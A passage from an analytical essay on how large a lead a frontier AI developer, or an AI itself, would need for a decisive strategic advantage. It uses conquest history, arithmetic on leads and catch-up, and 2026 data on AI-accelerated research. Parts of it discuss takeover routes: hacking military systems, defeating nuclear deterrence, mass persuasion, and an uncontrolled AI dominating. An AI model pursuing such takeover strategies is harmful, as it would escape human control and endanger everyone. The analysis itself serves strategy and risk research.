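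Smallpox reached central Mexico with the Spanish and contributed significantly to the fall of Tenochtitlan. The researcher Matthew Barnett argued that Old World diseases explained the American conquests better than technology or strategy did. Kokotajlo replied that disease didn't help Albuquerque in Asia, and that even if it had cut the Aztecs' strength by 90%, Cortés would still have been enormously outnumbered. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90% of its people also loses its chain of command, so its strength falls by far more than 90%. Kokotajlo conceded that his lesson from the conquests might apply only in times of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories.

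People also disagree about how large the Spanish lead was. One reader cited a military historian who put Native American weapons thousands of years behind those of the Old World. If the historian is right, Mexico and Peru show what a huge lead can do, and Albuquerque is the main example of what a small one can do. His enemies had comparable weapons, though his ships may have given him a considerable advantage, and he seized ports, not the large inland states.

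Luck also mattered. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of his men, and Kokotajlo himself says the expedition was nearly destroyed several times. He guessed that six to twelve other parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or other causes.

These conquests show most clearly that the lead required depends on how divided the other side is. A modest advantage may be enough against people who will help the newcomer defeat their neighbours. But neither Spain nor Portugal came close to ruling the world, and conquest has tended to stop being worthwhile long before that point. Another commenter on the talk estimated that large premodern empires reached a limit of about 60 million people, and said that the Mongol empire, which reached roughly 110 million, split within a generation. Although no conqueror has yet shown how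 to get past that limit, an AI with fast communications and loyal copies might do so.

### A small firm against the world's armies

Christiano raised an objection about scale in a guest passage for Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter. He argued that a small group with better technology will usually still do research more slowly than the rest of the world, and will normally sell or lease the technology because it is worth more when more people use it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else.

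In the comments on the post, he added that 1,000-fold growth would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that even 10,000-fold growth would give it only a modest fraction of world output. Both claims fit the figures. A team that started with a billion dollars would have a trillion after growing 1,000-fold and 10 trillion after growing 10,000-fold. In 2014 the world spent somewhat under two trillion dollars on its armed forces, out of a total output of about 80 trillion.

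But a larger firm needs a smaller increase. Aschenbrenner already expected single computing clusters to cost more than $100 billion. A developer with that budget would need about a twentyfold increase to overtake the military spending of 2014, compared with nearly two-thousandfold for Christiano's team. Christiano's estimate was reasonable for a start-up but is a poor guide to companies that now spend as much as some governments.

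A reader called diegocaleiro thought the standard was too high. He argued that an AI project might need to overpower only the armies of the northern hemisphere, which are a small part of the economy, or that it might steal wealth faster than others could create it. Christiano replied that stealing wealth this way would require being better at theft than the rest of the world. He said war needs large investments in people and equipment, and he thought AI looked better suited to production. He thought governments were much more likely to seize a very productive firm's assets than the firm was to rob the world without serious consequences. He allowed that if AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%, but he thought this unlikely.

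A small organisation can also take control of a much larger one. An AI might do so by advising one side in a world war, as Kokotajlo later suggested in the same discussion. A company did something similar in Bengal. Before the battle of Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive of the British East India Company won over Mir Jafar, who commanded the army of Bengal's ruler. Much of that army changed sides, and the company later acquired the right to collect Bengal's taxes without ever having to outproduce Bengal.

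Bostrom expected governments to nationalise any project that they believed was close to takeoff. The lead would then belong to a state that already had an army, a tax base and perhaps nuclear weapons. In a later exchange with Kokotajlo, Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that faster progress would shorten the time this took. His objection is therefore much weaker when applied to a state, or a company that controls one, than to a private company acting alone.

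### Factories, energy and testing

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first developer of superintelligence will overpower everyone else. Its supporters expect AI to take over AI research, so that even a small lead becomes impossible to close. They then expect the leader to use its AI to produce cyberweapons, drone swarms, missile defences and much larger factories, and to be able to disarm its rivals without suffering much harm itself. Even if an AI designs the weapons, somebody still has to make them. The paper contrasts this doctrine with a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to do much of people's work without giving any country weapons that could defeat all the others.

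New weapons normally take a long time. A forecast of military technology from Brookings, an American research institute, notes that many defence systems take a couple of decades to develop. Suppose that 12 of those 20 years go into design and 8 into testing and production. If AI makes design 100 times faster and leaves the rest alone, the total is

12/100 + 8 = 8.1 years

If testing and production also become ten times faster, the total time falls to about 11 months. The split between design and production is hypothetical, but with any split, the slowest step soon determines the total. Kokotajlo's 30-year calculation assumes that every step speeds up equally.

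Simulation can replace some tests, and an AI might find designs that existing factories can make. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, said in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that the military effect of AI depends on the timeframe and how it is used. He agreed that AI equivalent to something like 10,000 tireless Einsteins would produce many breakthroughs.

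Aschenbrenner expects robots to remove the industrial limit too. He thinks economies could grow by tens of percent a year, with robot factories producing billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors. If two countries start equal, and the leader grows by 30% a year while its rival grows by 5%, the leader's economy is only 24% larger after one year but more than eight times larger after ten. That supports his claim that the leader's economy would be far ahead within a decade, but not the idea that a few months of growth would be enough to dominate.

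The country with the best AI may be slower to build computing clusters. Aschenbrenner expected a trillion-dollar cluster to need 100 gigawatts of power, and he thought construction would limit the largest clusters more than chips would. In the decade before he wrote, China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. He therefore thought China could outbuild the United States, even though American laboratories had better algorithms.

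In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use these limits to argue that a decisive advantage may require a very large lead. They imagine AI progress as a series of levels, where a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not necessarily one at level 29. They cite earlier work by the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied how previous general-purpose technologies affected military power and doubted that AI advances would quickly bring dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and robotics has so far progressed too slowly to supply them quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't consider these arguments conclusive, and the arguments are weaker if a single level of progress is very large, as it might be during an intelligence explosion.

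They add that a very fast takeoff makes people more likely to lose control of their AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. That is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't make a unipolar outcome less likely, because the AI itself could dominate.

Aschenbrenner's strongest claim is that in a rapid intelligence explosion like this, a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, because the leader could have substantially superhuman systems while its rivals had only roughly human-level ones. By the 30-year calculation, a three-month lead would be enough only if progress were 120 times faster. But he has in mind a different route that needs few new factories. The first superintelligences might shut down enemy forces by hacking them, threaten opposing leaders with a limited number of drones, or design biological weapons.

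Hacking looks like the quickest of these, since software doesn't have to be manufactured. The attacker would still have to disable many separate military systems at once, including some that are not connected to any network, without a full rehearsal. Aschenbrenner admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how many obstacles will slow progress. It seems possible that a lead of months would be decisive, but only if the takeoff is very fast and a weapon is nearly ready to use.

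### Nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons increase the lead needed even further, because a country that loses a war can still destroy the victor's cities. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only under two conditions. The jump in military capability must be extremely rapid, since rivals could otherwise keep up with their own projects. It must also undermine nuclear deterrence, the threat to strike back after an attack. Katzke and Futerman note that the United States might win an all-out war with China today but is unwilling to risk losing even one major city to do so. They criticize racing to build superintelligence, and they assume for the sake of argument that it would meet both conditions, without claiming that it would.

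Aschenbrenner thinks a lead in AI would probably be enough to overcome a rival's nuclear forces. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers, and millions of mouse-sized drones could sneak in and sabotage them. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. As an early sign of what defences can do, he notes that Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99% of the roughly 300 missiles and drones Iran launched at Israel in 2024.

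With nuclear warheads, 99% would be a disaster. Suppose that a rival has 300 warheads, and that the leader has a 99% chance of destroying or intercepting each one, independently of the others. On average three get through. The chance that none does is

0.99^300 ≈ 5%

For a 95% chance of escaping untouched, the leader would need about a 99.98% chance of stopping each warhead. It would also have to know before attacking that it could do this, and no test could show that convincingly. A leader willing to risk losing some of its cities, as Bostrom thought an AI might be, could accept a lower chance of stopping each warhead.

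The American nuclear monopoly shows how much the number of weapons matters. Members of Grace's reading group disagreed about whether the United States could have used its monopoly to dominate. One thought it could have hit Soviet cities with its first few bombs and made more before the Soviet Union recovered. Another replied that the Soviet Union had good air defences and had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. He expected that losing a few cities would only have provoked it into overrunning the rest of Europe. Nobody can settle this, but a four-year lead was not obviously enough while bombs were scarce.

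Retaliation matters less if the leader never has to attack. Bostrom imagined a leader so far ahead in persuasion that it could convince most people in other countries to lay down their arms. Such a campaign would need no factories and give nobody a reason to launch a missile, but it would have to persuade the governments that control the missiles. There is no historical case from which to estimate how large that lead would need to be.

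## How a lead grows or shrinks as progress speeds up

In his 2019 post on soft takeoff, Kokotajlo also tried to show that one project could get a large lead and keep it for years while progress sped up around it. He later decided that this part of the argument was wrong because he had confused a capability lead with a clock-time lead.

### Private ideas and public ideas

In Kokotajlo's model, several projects look for new ideas. A project that finds one can share it with everyone or keep it private, although others may later find it themselves. Each project can use its own private ideas and all public ideas, and the more ideas it can use, the faster it finds new ones.

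Every project can use public research, so the one with the most private ideas has the most ideas in total. It also works fastest, so its lead over the second project keeps growing. The leader can therefore pull ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo made this point in reply to people who said that no company could innovate that fast.

Private ideas can get out through leaks, spying, or products that buyers can copy. Kokotajlo expected this spread to speed up much less than AI research, since people would still run the companies and do much of the spying. He also thought a leader could go about five years without selling its best work, living on money from investors, a parent company or a government. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was then losing roughly a billion dollars a year.

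He explained his mistake in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage. In the model, the leader's margin in ideas grows, and he had treated this as a growing lead in years.

Two projects that keep all their ideas private follow the same path at different times, so as progress speeds up, the leader's margin in ideas grows while its lead in time stays fixed. In the same way, if two identical cars accelerate up a motorway ramp three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

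Real projects also use public research. Kokotajlo imagined a leader that finds 10% of its new ideas itself and gets 90% from public sources. Most of the acceleration then comes from public research, which speeds up the leader and its rival equally. The leader's margin in ideas still grows slightly, but its lead in clock time shrinks dramatically.

Some invented numbers show how. A leader has 300 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, so the lead is three years. Shared progress then becomes ten times faster, and the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year. The lead is now

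300 / 1,000 = 0.3 years

The leader still has all 300 of its extra ideas, and nobody has stolen any. Suppose the leader now gains 1,000 ideas a year, 900 of them public and 100 its own, while the follower gets the same 900 and finds 90 more. After three years the leader's margin has grown to 330 ideas, but the follower can gain that many in four months (330/990 of a year). By Kokotajlo's 30-year standard, a leader would need a three-year lead at this speed. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

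He still thought one company might manage it if it did a large enough share of the work. He guessed that 30% of the strategically relevant research would probably be enough at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The same arithmetic makes that look optimistic. If 300 of the leader's 1,000 yearly ideas are private and the follower finds none of its own, the lead after three years is 1,200/700, or about 1.7 years. The lead takes six years to grow to three years. It would grow faster if the leader's private ideas also sped up its research, but most real followers make some discoveries of their own.

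A reader of the review suggested that secrets might keep leaking at the same pace while research sped up. Kokotajlo agreed that this made a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier periods of fast growth, but he wasn't sure it outweighed the automatic shrinking of the lead. If every private idea leaked after six months and the follower could use it immediately, the lead could never exceed six months, however fast research went. But a leader that found 1,000 ideas a year would have 500 that nobody else had, compared with 50 for a leader that found 100 a year.

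### What a six-month lead is worth

If capability grows exponentially at rate g, and the follower is on the same path a time t behind, the leader's capability divided by the follower's is

e^(gt)

If a capability doubles every year, its growth rate g is ln 2, or about 0.69 per year. A six-month lead then puts the leader at about 1.4 times the follower's level. If the lead stays at six months, this ratio rises quickly as the doubling time falls.

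| Capability doubles every | Ratio from a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 2 |
| 3 months | 4 |
| 1 month | 64 |

These ratios are easy to misread because capability has no natural unit. Having 64 times as many equally good workers is an advantage that is easy to understand, but training with 64 times as much computing power might produce a model that is only somewhat better at most jobs.

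If shared progress becomes ten times faster and the lead becomes ten times shorter, gt doesn't change, and neither does the ratio. A three-year lead with yearly doubling is an eightfold advantage, and so is a 0.3-year lead when doubling takes a tenth as long. The leader is just as far ahead in capability, but it has less than four months to use the advantage instead of three years. One reader of Kokotajlo's review asked whether the ability to dominate should depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo answered that it might, and that his model was "a bit janky" on this point. The ratio may matter more for persuasion or hacking, but anything that requires building factories needs a long enough lead in time.

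Growth might also accelerate without limit, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. A simple example is dC/dt = C², where C is capability. Its solution is C = 1/u, where u is the time remaining until the curve becomes vertical. A follower a time t behind has capability 1/(u + t), which makes the ratio

(u + t) / u = 1 + t/u

With a six-month lead, the leader's level is 1.5 times the follower's a year before the leader's curve becomes vertical, 7 times a month before and about 180 times a day before. The lead in time stays at six months. Physical limits would eventually stop the leader's growth, and the follower would reach the same limits six months later unless the leader had used those months to prevent it.

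### Whether one project can outrun the rest

How much a lead grows depends on whether the leader can make most of its progress alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated this with Robin Hanson in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might build an AI that could improve its own design, and that each improvement would make it better at finding the next. He compared this to the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each fission caused an average of 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled about every two minutes. If the average had been slightly below one, the reaction would have died out. He also pointed out that human brains resemble chimpanzee brains but can do far more.

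Hanson replied that farming and industry had each made the world economy grow much faster without leaving a single town or company in charge, because others copied the innovators or traded with them. He expected AI to need more knowledge and more separate tools than any one team could produce, so he thought projects that shared parts would beat those that made everything themselves. Yudkowsky doubted that AIs with different designs could easily exchange parts of their minds.

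Hanson was right that capable AI would need a lot of accumulated content, since developers train their models on much of what people have written. Yudkowsky doubted that AI systems could exchange parts, but this has mattered less than either of them might have expected, because developers can train one model on another's answers even if the two share no internal structure.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already changing the economy. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubled in a single year. In such a world, many organisations would be using AI for research by the time the leader reached the critical period, so there would be rapid progress outside the leading project.

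AI is now speeding up research at the companies developing it, while the world economy is growing by far less than the 19% a year needed to double in four years. Christiano's prediction could still come true, because the four-year doubling may not have started yet. But progress that begins inside a few companies is easier to keep private than progress spread across the whole economy.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, defended something close to Yudkowsky's view in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He expects superintelligence to come from someone discovering a simpler, more brain-like way of learning that needs relatively few chips, rather than from large language models. He guessed that once such a system did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 more person-years of work. Thirty person-years is three years for a team of ten and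 under four months for a team of a hundred, so a group with even a modest head start could finish before its rivals understood what it had found.

A short recipe is also easy to steal, and a large company that learned of it could put far more people and chips to work on it. Byrnes's premise about language models looks weaker than it did in 2025. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the company's recent models have transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. A different kind of AI could still overtake these models, but it would compete with large companies whose own systems could help them copy it.

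The British research organisation Forethought has studied an explosion that involves software alone. AI does all the research on better algorithms, while the number of chips stays the same. The key parameter is r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. If A is the efficiency of the software and R is the total effort, then

A ∝ R^r

With a fixed number of chips, more efficient software means more or better AI researchers, so effort accumulates at a rate proportional to A. This gives

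dR/dt = k·R^r

for some constant k. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, growth keeps accelerating until software approaches its limits, and if r is below 1, it slows down. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. For r = 1.2 that is 0.89, so each doubling takes 11% less time. For r = 0.7 it is 1.35, so each takes 35% longer. Yudkowsky's reactor had the same kind of threshold at one.

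In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), written for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. They guessed that fully automating AI research would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, and that software could improve by another 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits. They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in under a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

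The estimated range for r includes values on both sides of the threshold, so we can't tell from it whether an explosion would keep going. Research also needs chips to run experiments, and AI workers can't make up for every shortage by thinking. An explosion would not by itself lengthen a lead measured in calendar time. If a rival automates its research three months later and follows the same path, it stays three months behind. But if three years of progress now fit into one, those three months are worth about nine months of progress at the earlier pace.

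### How a follower catches up

Publication has probably done the most to spread AI methods. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a public paper in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and published its method. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that AI capabilities spread so quickly that countries can't gain a lasting lead by giving up safety rules.

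A follower that knows the leader's methods may still lack its chips. But better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of capability. If the amount needed falls by a factor of a each year, a follower with one tenth of the leader's computing power can match the leader's current model after

ln 10 / ln a years

Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which gives a delay of 15 months. The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a much higher rate, which would reduce the delay to about seven months. A critic objected that the post's result depends heavily on a few models, including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of computing power to make up for inefficient methods. Later models can match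 such a model with much less computing power because it used more than it needed. The sixfold estimate is therefore safer to use when a follower is chasing an efficient leader.

Skilled staff who leave take unpublished methods with them. A departing researcher can also tell a rival which approaches failed, which may save it months of expensive experiments. During the Industrial Revolution, Britain tried to keep such knowledge from spreading by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and restricting exports of machinery. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left anyway in 1789 and built similar machines in Rhode Island. A group of people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021.

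Theft can transfer either methods or a finished model. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, but it still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb, because it also needed uranium, reactors and trained engineers. A reader of Kokotajlo's 2019 post thought that a slower team might likewise need too long to learn to use stolen source code well. But a thief with enough chips can run stolen weights almost immediately, which briefly reduces the clock-time lead to nearly zero. A thief who doesn't understand how the leader trained the model may then fall behind again, unless the model is good enough at research to make up for that.

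Followers can also train on a leader's outputs, a practice called distillation. In 2023 researchers at Stanford made a small Meta model much better at following instructions by training it on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The project, called Alpaca, cost less than $600. A developer can block suspicious accounts and hide its model's written reasoning, but it still has to show paying customers the answers. Distillation only works on models that outsiders can use, so it doesn't directly help a follower catch up with a system that the leader keeps for itself.

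### How a leader pulls away

Developers slow all of these channels through secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the evidence was commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that removing it made METR's work harder to check.

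Christiano objected that if a company keeps its inventions secret by refusing to sell them, it has less money for chips and further research, and when the economy is growing quickly it soon becomes poor compared with its rivals. Wei Dai, another reader of Kokotajlo's post, suggested selling the service without revealing the secret, as Google does with its search engine. Most AI developers do this now, although it exposes them to distillation. A government could avoid the problem by taxing the growing economy to fund a secret project.

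Money also helps a leader stay ahead. According to Kokotajlo's review, the leading project attracts talented staff and investors more easily, its products may bring in more data as more people use them, and large companies sometimes lobby for regulations that keep competitors out. Computing power might now be the most important thing money buys, because it is needed for training, for experiments and for running the AIs that do the research.

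A developer can use its own AI to widen its lead if rivals don't have an equally good one, but selling access to that AI weakens the advantage. *My picture of the present in AI* says it's possible that most staff at Google DeepMind use Anthropic's models through a deal over computing power. If so, Anthropic's released models speed up one of its main rivals, and only its unreleased models help Anthropic alone.

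Leaders sometimes give up part of a lead voluntarily. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the company had probably lost a good part of a lead of several months as a result. Anthropic has since postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights from theft. It has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. According to the newsletter, outsiders probably can't check either promise. A six-week delay shortens a lead by six weeks if everyone else carries on, but theft of the weights could shorten it far more.

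### How much AI now speeds up AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of tasks that the company's agents completed unaided. Between March and October 2026, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and the heaviest-using tenth each used at least $23,000 worth.

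Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) notes that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so some of the improvement may not come from better models. Infobae also reports that staff credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Pretraining researchers on GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights.

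As long as people come up with most of the ideas, a rival can get those ideas by hiring the people who have them. If AI models take over that work, hiring away staff will matter less and stealing model weights will matter more.

OpenAI's agents are doing much more work, but this hasn't yet produced a comparable jump in results. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the agents' working time per researcher grew elevenfold between May and October. It also reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For comparison, it cites an estimate by Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, of 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. The periods differ, so the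 comparison is rough, but it suggests a speed-up of about 17%.

A large gain in one part of research often produces only a small gain overall. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times faster but total progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. Engineering is only part of the labour, experiments need chips as well as labour, and algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. If they account for 70% and progress on them goes 1.25 times faster, the total is

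0.3 + 0.7 × 1.25 = 1.175

OpenAI has warned that chips and hard-to-automate work could hold research back, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show that the research tasks AI can manage are much shorter than benchmark-based forecasts predict.

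METR found a larger effect at Anthropic, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that research done by AI probably caused most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, though Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report. Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work and takes some part in more than 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

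If capability used to double every year, a six-month lead made the leader about 1.4 times as capable as the follower, and doubling the pace raises that ratio to 2. METR's range gives ratios from about 1.6 to 2.8. Whether the lead also grows in months depends on how fast rivals are moving. If the leader moves at twice the old pace and the follower at 1.2 times, the leader gains an extra 0.8 years of progress at the old pace each year, and the follower needs 0.8/1.2 years, or eight months, to make that up. If both move at twice the old pace, the lead in months stays the same. METR's figure for Anthropic and the index figures for OpenAI measure different things over different periods, so they don't show that Anthropic is pulling away like this.

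Other evidence suggests that much of the acceleration is shared. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and with several leading developers' growing use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. When several developers adopt the same method, it speeds them all up, like the wind in Kokotajlo's analogy.

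The change is much sharper in OpenAI's data on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure the model's prediction errors as loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

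Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A drop of that size would take more than three and a half years at the older rate, but takes about six months at the newer one. A rival six months behind OpenAI on the newer path would therefore have a base model with a loss higher by about the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though equal drops in loss needn't bring equal gains in ability.

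It is less clear how much of this change comes from AI. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Pachocki expects that AI could bring many basic advances in pretraining in quick succession, as soon as 2027. A leader that made such advances first could keep them private, and its rivals might learn of them only when it released a much better model. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI gave up a little of that secrecy by publishing its loss figures.

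Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his own company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, so it misses everything that stage adds. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives his examples in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A developer can therefore gain or lose a large lead without any change in loss, and a sevenfold acceleration in loss doesn't mean capability is growing seven times faster.

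Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, less than outsiders had generally assumed. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms and expects AI to find more of them, even if training runs don't get much larger. Progress through algorithms makes a lead less secure in one respect, because a rival with fewer chips could overtake the leader by finding or stealing a better method. It also makes a lead harder to see, since nobody has to build an enormous new data centre to pull ahead. Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, but it can't be sure without access to their figures.

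## How far apart the leading developers are now

No developer can see its rivals' internal work, so even Anthropic has to guess how it compares with them. Outsiders know even less. They mostly give released models the same tests and use the scores to estimate how many months apart the developers are.

### Turning scores into months

A single test soon stops being useful, because every strong model gets nearly everything right. Epoch AI gets around this by fitting one statistical model to many benchmarks (standard tests) at once. Its Epoch Capabilities Index gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve, which we can write as

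1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Suppose two models have capabilities of 160 and 165, and a is 0.2. They score about 98% and 99% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140, so they look nearly equal. They score 27% and 50% on one with a difficulty of 165. The harder benchmark is much stronger evidence of which model is better, and the index gives it more weight.

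The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete, as METR measures it.

Dividing a gap in points by the usual rate of progress converts it to time. At Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year, a 2-point gap is about seven weeks. Another method is to check how long ago the leader had the follower's current score. The two methods can give different answers because scores rise in steps as developers release new models. On April 20, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6 in Epoch's data. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, with 153.5. But three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4. By the first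 method, that 7.8-point gap is about six and a half months.

The newsletter post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes the backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) from the forward-looking gap (how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level). The forward-looking gap is the clock-time lead, which is what matters in a takeoff. If the leader gains 20 points a year, the follower gains 15, and they are 5 points apart, the backward-looking gap is three months and the forward-looking gap is four. Most published figures are backward-looking, because estimating the forward-looking gap requires a forecast.

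### How long leaders last

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026). The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks.

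A model's time in first place is how long it took any developer, including its own, to release a higher-scoring one. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.7, seven weeks before GPT-5.5 Pro beat that score, and no rival model that Epoch scored in between beat it. The median of seven weeks in first place therefore understates how long a developer can stay ahead. This measure also counts a lead of a fraction of a point the same as a larger one, although Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro's score runs from 155.8 to 167.5.

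The lead was still narrow in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but Fable 5.1 led on the software engineering version, with 167 to Astra's 164.

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that month, Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 led only at maximum effort. One setting lower, the top models tied at 62. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked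 GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, but found it poor at software engineering.

### Near ties that hide differences

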